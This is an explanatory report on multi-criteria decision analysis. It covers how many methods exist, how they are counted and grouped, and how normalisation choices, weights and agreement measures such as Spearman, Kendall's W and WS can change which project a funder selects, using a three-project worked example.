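# Multi-criteria decision analysis: how many methods exist and whether the choice of method changes what gets chosen

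## What goes into a multi-criteria analysis and what comes out

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a branch of operational research, the mathematical study of how organisations plan and decide. It supplies procedures for comparing options on several criteria at once. A ministry might use it to weigh road schemes on cost, safety and noise, or a foundation might use it when it can't fund every good application. Some authors call it multi-criteria decision making (MCDM) or multiple attribute decision making (MADM). *Fifty years of multiple criteria decision analysis* (Greco, Słowiński and Wallenius, 2025) describes aggregation as the main challenge, because the criteria usually conflict and the analyst has to combine them into one model of what the decision-maker values. Researchers have proposed more than two hundred named methods for this, and two methods can rank the same data differently.

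### The performance table

An analysis starts with a list of options, which much of the literature calls "alternatives", and a list of criteria for scoring each one. The scores go in a performance table, usually with a row for each option and a column for each criterion. Some columns contain measurements, such as calls handled per hour, and others contain expert judgements. On some criteria, such as distance to the nearest trunk road, a higher number is worse, and the analyst has to allow for that before combining the columns.

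The numbers can also be on different types of scale. *How to support the application of multiple criteria decision analysis* (Cinelli, Kadziński and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes ordinal scales, which only put options in order, from interval and ratio scales, on which the size of a difference is meaningful. Some methods use the size of the gap between two scores. Others use only which score is higher, so a lead of 2 points can count as much as a lead of 50.

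In an example that this report will reuse, a funder has three projects, and reviewers have scored each one from 0 to 100 on three criteria, where higher is always better.

| Project | Criterion 1 (weight 0.4) | Criterion 2 (weight 0.3) | Criterion 3 (weight 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| B | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| C | 70 | 85 | 20 |

A and C are strong on the first two criteria and weak on the third. B is middling throughout.

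### Where the method enters

The weights are numbers attached to the criteria, and they are the only part of the table that depends on the method, which determines what they mean. The analyst uses the method to turn the table into a result.

Often the first step is normalisation, which converts scores in different units to a common scale so that pounds and decibels can enter the same calculation. The three projects already share a scale of 0 to 100, but many methods would rescale the columns anyway, for instance by setting the lowest score in each column to 0 and the highest to 1. Then comes the aggregation rule, the step that turns scores and weights into a ranking or a choice. The most familiar rule is the weighted sum, also called simple additive weighting (SAW), which multiplies each score by its criterion's weight and adds the results:

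V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

Here each v is an option's score on a criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. This additive form is standard in the UK civil service. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), from the Government Analysis Function, bases its advice on it.

Corrente, Greco and Zappalà (2024), in *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression*, group aggregation rules into three families. A value function, of which the weighted sum is the simplest case, gives each option a single number. An outranking relation compares options in pairs, and one option outranks another when enough weighted criteria favour it and no criterion counts too heavily against it. The third family consists of "if…, then…" rules that the analyst derives from examples of the decision-maker's own decisions.

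These families differ mainly in compensation, the extent to which a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. Among scoring methods, Cinelli and colleagues place the weighted average at the fully compensatory end and the harmonic mean near the other end. Outranking methods allow little or no compensation. Two analysts could agree on every score and weight in the table and still judge Project A differently if only one of them uses a rule that lets its 100 make up for its 10.

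### Choosing, ranking and sorting

The decision-maker may want one of several kinds of answer. In a choice problem, the analyst looks for the best option or a small set of the best. In a ranking problem, the analyst orders all the options from best to worst. In a sorting problem, the analyst assigns each option to one of several classes fixed in advance, such as unacceptable, acceptable, good and very good. Ranking gets the most attention. Among 56 publications on how to conduct an MCDA or select a method, Cinelli and colleagues found that 75% considered ranking and roughly 45% considered each of the other two.

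In sorting, unlike in ranking, the analyst compares each option with a norm or a reference profile rather than with the other options (Ersek Uyanık, 2023, *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*). All three projects could therefore be classed as "acceptable", or none of them. The only constraint is that an option better than another on every criterion cannot be placed in a worse class.

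Methods that compare options in pairs may leave two of them incomparable, so the ranking is only a partial order. This can be informative because it draws attention to options with very different profiles, but it may frustrate a decision-maker who wanted a single list. Some methods also produce scores, and the difference between two options' scores can be meaningful, while others give only each option's position.

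The Government Analysis Function distinguishes problems in which the options exclude one another from portfolio problems, in which the decision-maker can select several. The simplest way for a funder to build a portfolio is to rank the options and fund as many from the top as the budget allows, ignoring differences in cost and any interaction between projects. If two rankings disagree only about sixth and seventh place, the disagreement changes what gets funded when the budget allows six projects, but not when it allows three. In a sorting problem, a disagreement matters only when it moves an option into a different class.

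### Dominance and the limits of reasonable disagreement

One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. B, for example, would dominate a project that scored 60 on all three criteria. None of A, B and C dominates another. A and C each beat B on the first two criteria and lose to it on the third, and A beats C on the first criterion only.

Corrente and colleagues call dominance the only objective information in the scores, but also "quite poor", because in most pairs each option is better on at least one criterion. If scores on different criteria are unrelated and there are no ties, the chance that one of two options dominates the other is 1 in 4 with three criteria and 1 in 512 with ten.

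Dominance settles few comparisons, but methods should agree on those it does settle. *Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008) makes this precise for additive value functions, which convert the score on each criterion into a value along a curve that never falls and then add up the values. If one option dominates another, no such function can put the dominated option ahead, because it is not better on any criterion. If each option is better on some criterion, some functions put the first ahead and others put the second ahead. For example, a function that puts nearly all the value on criterion 1 ranks A above B, while one that puts nearly all of it on criterion 3 ranks B above A. So before the decision-maker expresses any preferences, all additive value functions agree on how two options compare exactly when one dominates the other. Fixing the weights at 0.4, 0.3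 and 0.3 leaves less room for disagreement, but methods can still differ in the shape of the curves or use a rule that does not add values at all.

The same authors require criteria to be monotone, meaning that improving an option on one criterion should never worsen its comparison with another option. A method that ranked a dominated option above the one dominating it would conflict with that condition, and the analyst should suspect a fault. Methods may rank A and B differently simply because they treat compensation differently, so that disagreement is not evidence of a fault.

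All this assumes that the table is complete. In the Government Analysis Function's fictional example of six options for a crisis response and training centre, one option is dominated by four others and another by two. It still advises against striking out either at that stage, because the criteria leave out cost, and a dominated option may be cheap. If the table is complete and the scores are right, a funder picking one project can safely set aside every dominated one, but this isn't safe for a funder picking three, because the second-best project may be dominated only by the best.

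### Measuring how far two rankings agree

The most direct way to test whether the method matters is to check whether two methods put the same option first or, if the funder supports k projects, how many projects appear in both top-k sets. Dividing that number by k gives the overlap, which is 1 when the funded sets are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. Both tests are blunt because a near tie at the cut-off counts as much as a complete reversal. Researchers comparing whole rankings more often report a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

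The usual one is Spearman's coefficient. Write d for the difference between an option's positions in the two rankings and n for the number of options. Then

rₛ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's coefficient is −1 for exactly opposite rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. If two rankings of ten options differ only in the order of the first two, two options have moved by one place each, so Σd² = 2 and the coefficient is 1 − 12/990, or 0.988. A reader would conclude from that figure that the methods practically agree, but a funder with one grant to give would give it to a different project. With fifty options, the same swap leaves the coefficient at 0.9999. The coefficient can also be low when both methods select the same project. If they agree on the best of ten options but rank the other nine in opposite orders, it is −0.45.

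Two other measures carry Kendall's name. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. In the ten-option example 44 of the 45 pairs agree, which gives 0.956. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, summarises any number of rankings at once. For m rankings of n options, add up the positions of each option and let S be the sum of squared deviations of these totals from their mean. Then, without ties,

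W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W runs from 0 to 1. If r̄ is the average of Spearman's rₛ over all pairs of m rankings, then W = (1 + (m − 1)r̄)/m. W is therefore about 0.5 for two unrelated rankings and about 0.1 for ten, so values from studies with different numbers of methods are not directly comparable.

None of these coefficients distinguishes a swap at the top from a swap at the bottom. Sałabun and Urbaniak (2020), in *A new coefficient of rankings similarity in decision-making problems*, proposed the WS coefficient to repair this. One ranking serves as the reference. If x is an option's position there and y its position in the other ranking,

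WS = 1 − Σ 2⁻ˣ · |x − y| / max(|1 − x|, |n − x|)

The fraction is the option's shift in rank divided by the largest shift possible from its position, and the factor 2⁻ˣ gives first place a weight of 1/2, second place 1/4, third place 1/8 and so on. With five options, swapping first and second gives a WS of 0.792 and swapping fourth and fifth gives 0.971, while Spearman's coefficient is 0.9 for both swaps. The table below shows the measures for three single swaps among ten options.

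| Positions swapped | Same top option | Overlap of top three | Spearman | Kendall's W | WS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | no | 3 of 3 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.913 |
| 3rd and 4th | yes | 2 of 3 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.972 |
| 9th and 10th | yes | 3 of 3 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.9996 |

WS is an improvement for a funder with one grant, but it is misleading for a funder with three. Swapping first and second place doesn't change which projects get funded, yet it lowers WS more than the swap that moves a grant from one project to another. The scale is also hard to interpret. Sałabun and Urbaniak class values above 0.808 as high similarity and values below 0.234 as low, so the first row of the table counts as high similarity even though the winner is different. The average WS over all possible rankings of ten options is 0.52, so a value near 0.5 indicates only chance agreement.

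WS also depends on which ranking is the reference. In one of their five-option tests, the last option jumps to first place and the rest move down one, which gives a WS of 0.68. In another, the first option drops to last and the rest move up one, which gives about a third. These are the same two rankings with the roles exchanged. This is not a problem when one ranking is known to be correct, but a comparison of two methods usually has no such ranking. The *Distance module* of the Python library pymcdm documents a variant, a distance named draWS, which counts every mismatch as an equal error however far the option has moved and then weights the errors by position.

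In *Beyond Single Rankings*, Cabral (2025) ranked nine cryptocurrencies using the weighted sum, the weighted product (which multiplies scores where the weighted sum adds them) and TOPSIS, a method based on distances to an ideal and a worst point. The correlations were 0.82 between the weighted sum and the weighted product, 0.78 between the weighted sum and TOPSIS, and 0.92 between the weighted product and TOPSIS, giving a W of 0.89. BNB and bitcoin stayed at the top and the larger movements came in the middle of the list, so an investor buying two coins had less reason to worry about the method than one buying five. For criteria on which lower is better, however, Cabral took reciprocals before applying the weighted sum and the weighted product but reversed the sign before applying TOPSIS, so only the 0.82 correlation isolates the effect of the aggregation rule.

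## How many methods exist and why the number keeps growing

Cabral's three methods are a small sample of what an analyst could have used. *Generalised framework for multi-criteria method selection* (Wątróbski, Jankowski and colleagues, 2018) describes 56 methods to help analysts pick one. The largest earlier study of this kind covered 29. *Recommending Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis Methods* (Cinelli, Kadziński and colleagues, 2021) covers more than 200 for the same purpose. That list was not meant to be complete and excludes methods designed for groups of decision-makers, so the full number is higher. *Development in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Research* (Zlaugotne and Gusca, 2026) gives the same round figure of 200.

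Software libraries contain fewer methods, but an analyst can run them without writing new code. *Enhancing Decision Analysis with a Large Language Model* (Pereira, Basilio and Santos, 2024) describes pyDecision, a free Python library with 70 methods. The *PyMCDM* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists 26 methods for version 1.4.0 of pymcdm.

| Collection | Methods | What the number covers |
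|---|---|---|
| Wątróbski and colleagues | 56 | includes combinations of two methods, fuzzy versions and numbered versions of one method |
| Cinelli and colleagues | more than 200 | methods for a single decision-maker, with no claim to be complete |
| pyDecision | 70 | includes rules that only produce weights, and voting rules |
| pymcdm 1.4.0 | 26 | leaves out 13 weighting rules and 10 normalisations, which have their own lists |

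### Why there is no single total

The counts differ partly because researchers disagree about when a variant becomes a separate method. Six of the 56 entries in the list by Wątróbski and colleagues combine two methods, and nine are fuzzy versions, which allow for vague scores. Without these, 41 remain. Six of the 41 are versions of ELECTRE, an outranking method, and three other methods appear twice. Counting ELECTRE and each of those three methods once leaves 33.

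Wątróbski and colleagues also described every method by nine characteristics, such as whether it uses weights and whether it gives a complete ranking. The 56 methods have only 31 different combinations of these characteristics. The weighted sum, TOPSIS, VIKOR (a method that looks for a compromise close to the best score on every criterion) and five others all have the same combination. They can still rank the same options differently, because the nine characteristics don't cover how each method does its arithmetic. Cinelli and colleagues used 156 characteristics, which separate methods more finely.

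Methods are also hard to count because some collections include parts of a procedure as methods. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), the decision-maker compares criteria or options two at a time, and the analyst turns the answers into numbers. Wątróbski and colleagues treat AHP as a complete method, while pymcdm lists it as a weighting rule. pyDecision's 70 methods include the Borda count, a voting rule from 1781. The *Encyclopedia of Multi-Attribute Decision Making (Madm)* (2026), a 700-page handbook from Elsevier, has separate sections for weighting methods, extensions, ranking methods and outranking methods.

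Analysts can also recombine the parts of these methods. For example, 5 normalisations, 10 weighting rules and 20 aggregation rules give 1,000 possible procedures. The parts in pymcdm give up to 26 × 13 × 10 = 3,380, though fewer are usable because some methods, including the outranking method PROMETHEE, have no separate normalisation step. Many of these procedures would produce the same ranking on a given table. But the list of 56 counts "AHP + TOPSIS" as a method, and there is no obvious reason to include that combination and leave out the others. More than 200 methods have names, and they draw on far fewer distinct ideas.

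### The families and when they appeared

| Family | How it reaches a result | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Value-based | turns each score into a value and combines the values into one number | weighted sum (1967), AHP (1977) |
| Distance-based | measures how far each option is from a best, worst or average reference point | VIKOR (1980), TOPSIS (1981), EDAS (2015) |
| Outranking | compares the options in pairs | ELECTRE (1966), PROMETHEE (1982) |
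| Decision rules | applies "if…, then…" rules drawn from earlier decisions | dominance-based rough set approach |
| Fuzzy extensions | replace exact numbers with graded ranges | fuzzy AHP (1983), fuzzy TOPSIS (2000) |
| Stochastic extensions | replace exact numbers with probability distributions | stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis |

An older classification divides methods into an American school, whose methods give each option one number, and a European school, whose methods use outranking. *A Systematic Review of the Applications of Multi-Criteria Decision Aid Methods (1977–2022)* (Basílio, Pereira and colleagues, 2022) follows this division and adds a mixed group that includes decision rules. TOPSIS and AHP belong to the same group in that scheme. The table separates them because distance-based methods such as TOPSIS usually take their reference points from the options being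 compared, so adding an option can change the scores of the others.

The methods that dominate the field today appeared between 1966 and 1982, but most of the others are much younger. According to the references in the pymcdm library, 18 of its 26 methods date from 2010 or later. All 18 give each option a score, so recent growth, at least in this library, has come from new ways to calculate one. The library includes only one outranking method, PROMETHEE, while the 2018 list has 19 among its 56 methods.

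The dominance-based rough set approach derives decision rules from a decision-maker's past choices. The analyst first sets aside choices that conflict with dominance, such as when a funder rejected one project but accepted another that was no better on any criterion. The analyst then looks for short rules that fit the consistent choices. Suppose these are "if criterion 1 is at least 60 and criterion 3 is at least 50, accept" and "if criterion 3 is at most 15, reject". The funder would accept Project B and reject Project A, and neither rule would cover Project C. Such rules need no weights, and a committee can read and challenge them, but the analyst needs enough past choices to derive them.

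The fuzzy and stochastic families are extensions that researchers can add to almost any other method. Fuzzy methods allow for vagueness in the scores, often by making each score a triangle with a lowest, a most plausible and a highest value. Suppose every reviewer's score in the example could be wrong by 10 points, but can't exceed 100. A's score on criterion 1 becomes (90, 100, 100) and B's becomes (55, 65, 75). Applying the weights to each of the three values gives a fuzzy weighted sum of (57, 67, 73) for A and (55, 65, 75) for B. To rank them, the analyst has to turn each triangle back into a single number, and the choice of how to do this can change the winner. A leads by 2 points on the most plausible values and by 0.7 on the average of the three values, but B leads by 2 on the highest values.

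Stochastic methods use probability distributions for the scores, the weights or both. The analyst works out how often each option would come first, usually by drawing thousands of random values. If the funder has no view about the weights and treats every combination as equally likely, the weighted sum puts B first in 46% of cases, A in 44% and C in 9%. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, A comes first, but that ranking alone would not show the funder that the choice between A and B depends on the weights or that C is rarely the best option.

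### Where use is concentrated

Most of the 200 methods are little used. *Widely Used Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Methods* (Danielson, 2026) ranks the popular ones on web presence, academic mentions, number of papers, citations, published applications, and use in industry and the public sector. AHP came first on all six measures, followed overall by TOPSIS, PROMETHEE and VIKOR. Danielson presents this as a ranking of visibility and adoption, not of quality.

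An earlier draft, Danielson's *Popularity of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Methods* (2023), gives approximate numbers of papers.

| Method | First appeared | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| AHP | 1977 | 6,835 |
| TOPSIS | 1981 | over 4,900 |
| VIKOR | 1980 | about 1,500 |
| PROMETHEE | 1982 | about 1,400 |
| Analytic Network Process, an extension of AHP | 1996 | about 1,300 |
| ELECTRE | 1966 | over 1,000 |
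| Weighted sum and close relatives | 1960s | about 400 that use the name |

AHP and TOPSIS account for about two-thirds of the total, although a paper that uses two methods counts twice. These figures are rough, and elsewhere the same draft gives the number of TOPSIS papers as about 4,600 in one place and over 7,000 in another.

Other reviews identify the same leading methods. Basílio and colleagues found that AHP, TOPSIS and VIKOR were the most used methods in 23,494 documents, but they searched only for papers that named at least one of about 25 methods, so they could not have discovered a popular method missing from that list. *Analysis of trends and applications of Multi-Criteria Decision-Making methods*, which applied text mining to 14,089 articles, also identified AHP, TOPSIS and fuzzy variants as central.

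Counts of method names understate use of the weighted sum, because many companies and public bodies score options in a spreadsheet and never call it simple additive weighting. Danielson judges that weighted scoring is the second most common method in industry and may be level with AHP. Gaievskyi, Delfrate and colleagues (2025), in *Use of multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) to support decision-making during health emergencies*, avoided part of the problem by separately recording how each of 71 studies set its weights and how it combined the scores. AHP was the most common source of weights (27 studies), while the weighted sum was the most common way to combine scores (20 studies). Some of the thousands of papers that mention AHP probably use it only for the weights.

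Ranking the methods by overall popularity is itself a small multi-criteria problem, and the result depends on the method used. The 2023 draft put ELECTRE fourth and VIKOR fifth, while the 2026 article has VIKOR fourth. In the draft, ELECTRE's positions in the six lists add up to 32. VIKOR's add up to 21 over five lists, and it is missing from the sixth, which covers industrial use. Placing VIKOR tenth in that list would put it ahead of ELECTRE overall, eleventh would tie them, and twelfth would put ELECTRE ahead. Danielson combined the lists by "a qualitative averaging method", which could have produced any of these results.

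### Names, early arrival and real needs

Danielson argues in the draft that memorable acronyms, appealing stories and an early start explain much of this concentration. TOPSIS, for example, has the intuitive idea of an "ideal" solution. Researchers cite the methods they have heard of, which makes those methods better known. The most specific evidence comes from VIKOR, which dates from 1980 but only received its current name in 1998, after which its papers and citations rose sharply. Cinelli and colleagues report that popularity, simplicity and intuitiveness are among the main reasons analysts give for choosing a method.

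VIKOR's growth may owe more to a 2004 comparison with TOPSIS than to the acronym. The comparison appeared in a leading journal and has more than 5,000 citations. The whole field was also expanding, so any method that was well known by the mid-2000s would have gained papers. Basílio and colleagues count an average of 123 papers a year in the decade before 2007 and 1,266 a year from 2007 to 2021.

An early start does not explain the order in the table either. ELECTRE is the oldest named method there but has fewer papers than five younger ones. The Best-Worst Method, which sets weights by comparing every criterion with the best and the worst one, appeared in 2015, and its founding paper had over 4,000 citations by the time of the draft. Danielson adds that the order of the five most popular methods is roughly the reverse of how well they follow established utility theory, but does not measure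 how well they follow it. The 2026 article says only that the patterns are "consistent with the possibility" that branding and accumulated visibility partly shape popularity. The evidence does not support a much stronger claim, since nobody has compared similar methods that differed only in their names.

The most charitable explanation for why researchers keep inventing methods is that the old ones have faults or don't fit the problem. The Best-Worst Method asks the decision-maker for fewer comparisons than AHP. Fuzzy methods accept a judgement such as "fairly good" where other methods require a number. The titles of the 2020 papers that introduced SPOTIS and RAFSI describe these methods as avoiding rank reversal, in which adding or removing one option changes the order of two others.

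A recent example is *TOPSIS-RAD* (Costa, Lima and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a repair to TOPSIS. Ordinary TOPSIS builds its ideal and worst points from the scores in the table, so one extreme option can shift the scale for all the others, and the ideal may have little to do with what the decision-maker wants. In the new version, the decision-maker sets a minimum and a desired level for each criterion. The analyst removes any option below a minimum before normalising, and lowers any score above the desired level to that level. A funder who set a minimum of 15 on criterion 3 would exclude Project A. If the desired level on criterion 2 were 70, Project C's score of 85 would count as 70.

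This meets a need, because some decision-makers have minimum standards and see no benefit beyond a certain point. Costa and colleagues' three toy examples show that each step works as designed, but they can't show that people make better decisions with the method. The paper also reviews at least five earlier modifications of TOPSIS, published between 2011 and 2019, that tackled rank reversal by changing the reference points or the normalisation. Each left some problem unsolved, which gave the next researcher a reason to publish another modification.

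Growth in the field also adds to the number of methods. Basílio and colleagues estimate that publications on multi-criteria methods grew by 14% a year, which doubles annual output about every five years. They also found that engineering and computer science had overtaken operational research as the main fields of application, and that researchers increasingly combine methods. A new combination applied to a new problem, such as choosing a supplier or a warehouse site, is a convenient subject for a paper. The number of methods can therefore grow faster than the number of problems that existing methods can't handle, though this doesn't prove that any particular method is unnecessary.

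### What agreement with older methods proves

Many inventors of new methods defend them by showing that they give similar rankings to the older methods they are supposed to improve on. *Simulation-Aided Analysis of a Deviation-Based Pairwise Assessment Ratio Technique (DEPART) for MCDM* (Keshavarz-Ghorabaee, Amiri and colleagues, 2025) is one example. DEPART normalises the scores and measures how far each option is from the best and worst scores on every criterion. It then takes the ratios of these distances for each pair of options and averages them using the criteria weights. Its claimed advantage is that it judges options relative to one another, whereas older methods assess each one separately.

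The first test used ten options, seven criteria and equal weights. DEPART's ranking had a correlation of 1 with EDAS, 0.987 with both WASPAS and COPRAS, 0.951 with VIKOR and 0.903 with TOPSIS. Keshavarz-Ghorabaee and colleagues conclude that the agreement is strong, "thereby confirming its validity". All six methods ranked the same option first, but WASPAS and COPRAS ranked one option second and the other four methods ranked another.

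Much of this agreement was built into the data, because one option dominates the other in 21 of the 45 pairs. If the scores on the seven criteria were unrelated, the expected number would be less than one. Any sensible method has to rank those 21 pairs the same way, so the high correlations provide little information about DEPART. The comparison methods also aren't independent of DEPART, because members of its team had helped develop EDAS, WASPAS and COPRAS. The test data came from an earlier paper by the lead author.

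The second test is more informative. It used 45,000 random problems with between 10 and 50 options and as many criteria, so dominance could hardly affect the results. DEPART's average correlation was above 0.9 with WASPAS and TOPSIS, above 0.95 with COPRAS and above 0.96 with EDAS. With VIKOR it was about 0.81 for the smallest problems and 0.75 for the largest. DEPART therefore behaves like most of the older methods, and almost exactly like EDAS.

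But it's hard to see how that supports the claim that DEPART is more reliable. Users of EDAS gain little by switching if DEPART ranks options the same way. Where the rankings differ, a correlation can't show whether the difference is an improvement or a mistake. Wątróbski and colleagues make a similar objection to choosing methods by benchmarking, which measures how far their solutions agree and can't identify the best method. Agreement is useful as a check for blunders, since a new method that had no correlation with any established one would probably contain an error, or at least need a very good explanation. To show that a new method is better, its inventors would need a standard other than the rankings of existing methods, such as a known correct answer or a property that the old methods lack.

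Keshavarz-Ghorabaee and colleagues suggest fuzzy, probabilistic and hybrid versions of DEPART as future work, so one new method may soon become four.

The three projects show how a new method can change the result for a reason unrelated to its main innovation. The weighted sum of the original scores puts A first, with 67 against B's 65. DEPART, with equal emphasis on the best and the worst scores, puts B first with 0.357, ahead of A with 0.330 and C with 0.313. B moves ahead because of DEPART's normalisation, not its pairwise ratios. DEPART divides each score by the square root of the sum of squares in its column, which widens the gap between A and B on criterion 3. An ordinary weighted sum of scores normalised this way also puts B ahead of A, by 0.618 to 0.513.

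## Putting criteria on one scale and setting their weights

DEPART rescales the scores by vector normalisation, one of four methods in common use. In the formulas, x is an option's score on one criterion, and min, max and Σ apply to all the scores in that criterion's column.

| Normalisation | Higher is better | Lower is better |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | (x − min) / (max − min) | (max − x) / (max − min) |
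| Maximum | x / max | min / x |
| Sum | x / Σx | (1/x) / Σ(1/x) |
| Vector | x / √Σx² | 1 − x / √Σx² |

For criteria where higher is better, all of these methods except min-max divide every score in the column by the same constant, so a score twice as large as another stays twice as large.

Analysts often use whichever normalisation a textbook attaches to a method. *Chapter 8 Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2025) begins the weighted sum by dividing by the maximum, while Maliene, Dixon-Gough and Malys, in *Dispersion of relative importance values contributes to the ranking uncertainty*, begin it by dividing by the sum. The original TOPSIS uses the vector formula, according to *Multi-Criteria Decision Making in Chemical and Process Engineering* (2024). Here is the weighted sum of the three projects under each normalisation, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 each time.

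| Normalisation | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | 67 | 65 | 59.5 | A, B, C |
| Min-max | 0.625 | 0.300 | 0.412 | A, C, B |
| Maximum | 0.729 | 0.789 | 0.672 | B, A, C |
| Sum | 0.306 | 0.401 | 0.293 | B, A, C |
| Vector | 0.513 | 0.618 | 0.481 | B, A, C |

B ranks first in three rows and last in another, even though every row uses the same scores, weights and aggregation rule.

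### Why the winner changes

The weights in a weighted sum set the exchange rate between the criteria's scales. With the raw scores, a point on criterion 3 is worth three-quarters of a point on criterion 1, because their weights are 0.3 and 0.4. Sum normalisation divides criterion 3 by 95 and criterion 1 by 235, which makes an original point on criterion 3 worth 1.86 original points on criterion 1. The same weights therefore represent a different preference after normalisation.

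Dividing each weight by the constant used to rescale its column, then scaling the results to add up to 1, gives weights that produce the same ranking from the raw scores.

| Normalisation | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Min-max | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Maximum | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Sum | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Vector | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

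A leads B by 35 points on criterion 1 and 15 on criterion 2, but trails by 55 on criterion 3, so B wins if criterion 3 has enough weight. Min-max normalization hurts B because it rescales the 20-point range of scores on criterion 2 and the 55-point range on criterion 3 to the same length, which makes each point on criterion 2 count for more than a point on criterion 3 before weights are applied.

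The analyst can undo this by multiplying each weight by the range of its criterion. The ranges are 35, 20 and 55, so the products are 14, 6 and 16.5, or 0.384, 0.164 and 0.452 after rescaling to sum to 1. These weights, applied to the min-max scores, give A 0.507, B 0.452 and C 0.301, which restores the raw order. With maximum normalisation, the analyst would instead multiply the weights by the criterion maxima of 100, 85 and 65.

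Criteria on which lower is better can be harder to correct. Suppose three options cost 10, 20 and 30. Min-max converts these to 1, 0.5 and 0, so both steps count equally. The maximum formula gives 1, 0.5 and 0.33, which makes the step from 10 to 20 three times as valuable as the step from 20 to 30. Changing the weight cannot undo this, because the formula is nonlinear.

When the options barely differ on a criterion, maximum normalisation leaves every score close to 1, as *Selected multi-criteria decision-making methods and their applications to product and system design* (2024) points out, so the criterion has little effect on the ranking. Min-max stretches the same trivial difference across the whole range from 0 to 1 and gives it the criterion's full weight.

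The correct order depends on what the funder meant by the weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If the funder meant that a point on criterion 1 is worth a third more than a point on either of the others, the raw order is correct. The unadjusted min-max result, which puts B last, is correct if the funder meant that moving from the worst project to the best on criterion 1 is worth a third more than the same move on either of the others. The analyst can't tell which from the weights alone, and has to know what question the funder was answering.

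### What the same number means in different methods

*On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) gives the definition used in multi-attribute value theory, the standard theory behind the weighted sum: a weight is the relative importance of moving a criterion from its worst level to its best. In the weighted product, by contrast, weights are exponents and set the trade-off between percentage changes, so dividing a column by a constant never alters the order. TOPSIS multiplies the scores by the weights and then squares the differences to get distances, so weights of 0.4 and 0.3 enter the squared distance as 0.16 and 0.09, a ratio of 16 to 9 instead of 4 to 3.

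In outranking, a weight is more like a number of votes than an exchange rate. Criteria 1 and 2 favour A over B, so A has 0.7 of the votes and B has 0.3. If A's score on criterion 3 rose from 10 to 60, the vote would not change, because B would still be ahead there. In the raw weighted sum, the same improvement would add 15 points to A's total. Some outranking methods also consider the size of a lead, but their weights still aren't exchange rates.

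In an example from *Selection of discrete multiple criteria decision making methods*, Haddad and Sanders ranked six US Coast Guard officers on six criteria, using the same weights for AHP and the outranking method PROMETHEE II. AHP put Officer A first and PROMETHEE II put Officer C first. Officer A had the lowest score on performance of duties, the criterion with the largest weight (0.296), but was only 0.001 behind the next lowest officer (0.152 against 0.153). That gap hardly affects a weighted sum. Their version of PROMETHEE II counted only which officer scored higher, so Officer A lost all five comparisons on that criterion.

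Haddad and Sanders then looked for the smallest change in a weight that would alter each ranking, and they recommend choosing the method whose ranking is harder to change. The smallest change was a 6.3% cut in one weight under AHP and a 2.0% cut in another under PROMETHEE II. Neither cut changed which option came first. The two percentages are also hard to compare, because a weight acts as an exchange rate in AHP and as voting power in PROMETHEE II.

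Using the same weights in two methods does not make them represent the same preferences. This limits most studies that compare methods, because they usually hold the weights fixed and attribute any disagreement to the aggregation rule. Maliene and colleagues, for example, ranked eleven housing areas in Liverpool on eighteen criteria, using five methods and one set of weights. Their formulas for two of the methods, the weighted sum and a revised form of AHP, differ only in whether they divide scores by the sum or the maximum. When those two disagree, it is because the exchange rates between criteria differ.

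Studies that put the same weights into different methods measure a real risk, because analysts do put one set of weights into whatever method their software offers. But these studies can't show how often two methods would disagree if both represented a person's preferences properly. To find that out, a researcher would have to convert the weights from one method to the other where a conversion exists, or ask people a separate question suited to each method.

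### Asking people for weights

The simplest procedure is direct rating, in which the decision-maker assigns a number to each criterion, perhaps by dividing 100 points among them. But people can do this without considering how much the options differ on each criterion. If every project scored between 64 and 66 on criterion 1, and scores are min-max scaled, that criterion's weight should be tiny, however important it sounds.

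Swing weighting takes each criterion's range of scores into account. The funder imagines a project with the worst score on every criterion (here 65, 65 and 10) and chooses which criterion to raise to its best score first. That improvement gets a rating of 100, and the funder rates the others against it. A funder who values a point on the three criteria at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would choose criterion 3 first, because raising it by 55 points is worth 16.5. Criterion 1 would get a rating of 85 and criterion 2 a rating of 36. Dividing each rating by their total gives the weights that restored the raw order under min-max. Criterion 3 has the largest of these weights, although the funder values a point on it less than a point on criterion 1.

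*Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) describes interviews in which analysts combined swing weighting with questions about hypothetical options to find out how much compensation between criteria each stakeholder would accept. This approach treats the aggregation rule as a stakeholder preference, whereas most analysts choose the rule themselves.

Experiments support the concern about ranges. Fischer (1995) found that direct importance weights did not respond to the range of outcomes, though value theory requires a larger weight for a larger range. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* reports that AHP and direct ratio weights responded significantly less to the range than swing and trade-off weights did. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, people adjusted their weights too little under both procedures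 tested. Weights based on an intuitive sense of the normal range were no better than the others, which weakens the defense that people asked about "importance" already have such a range in mind.

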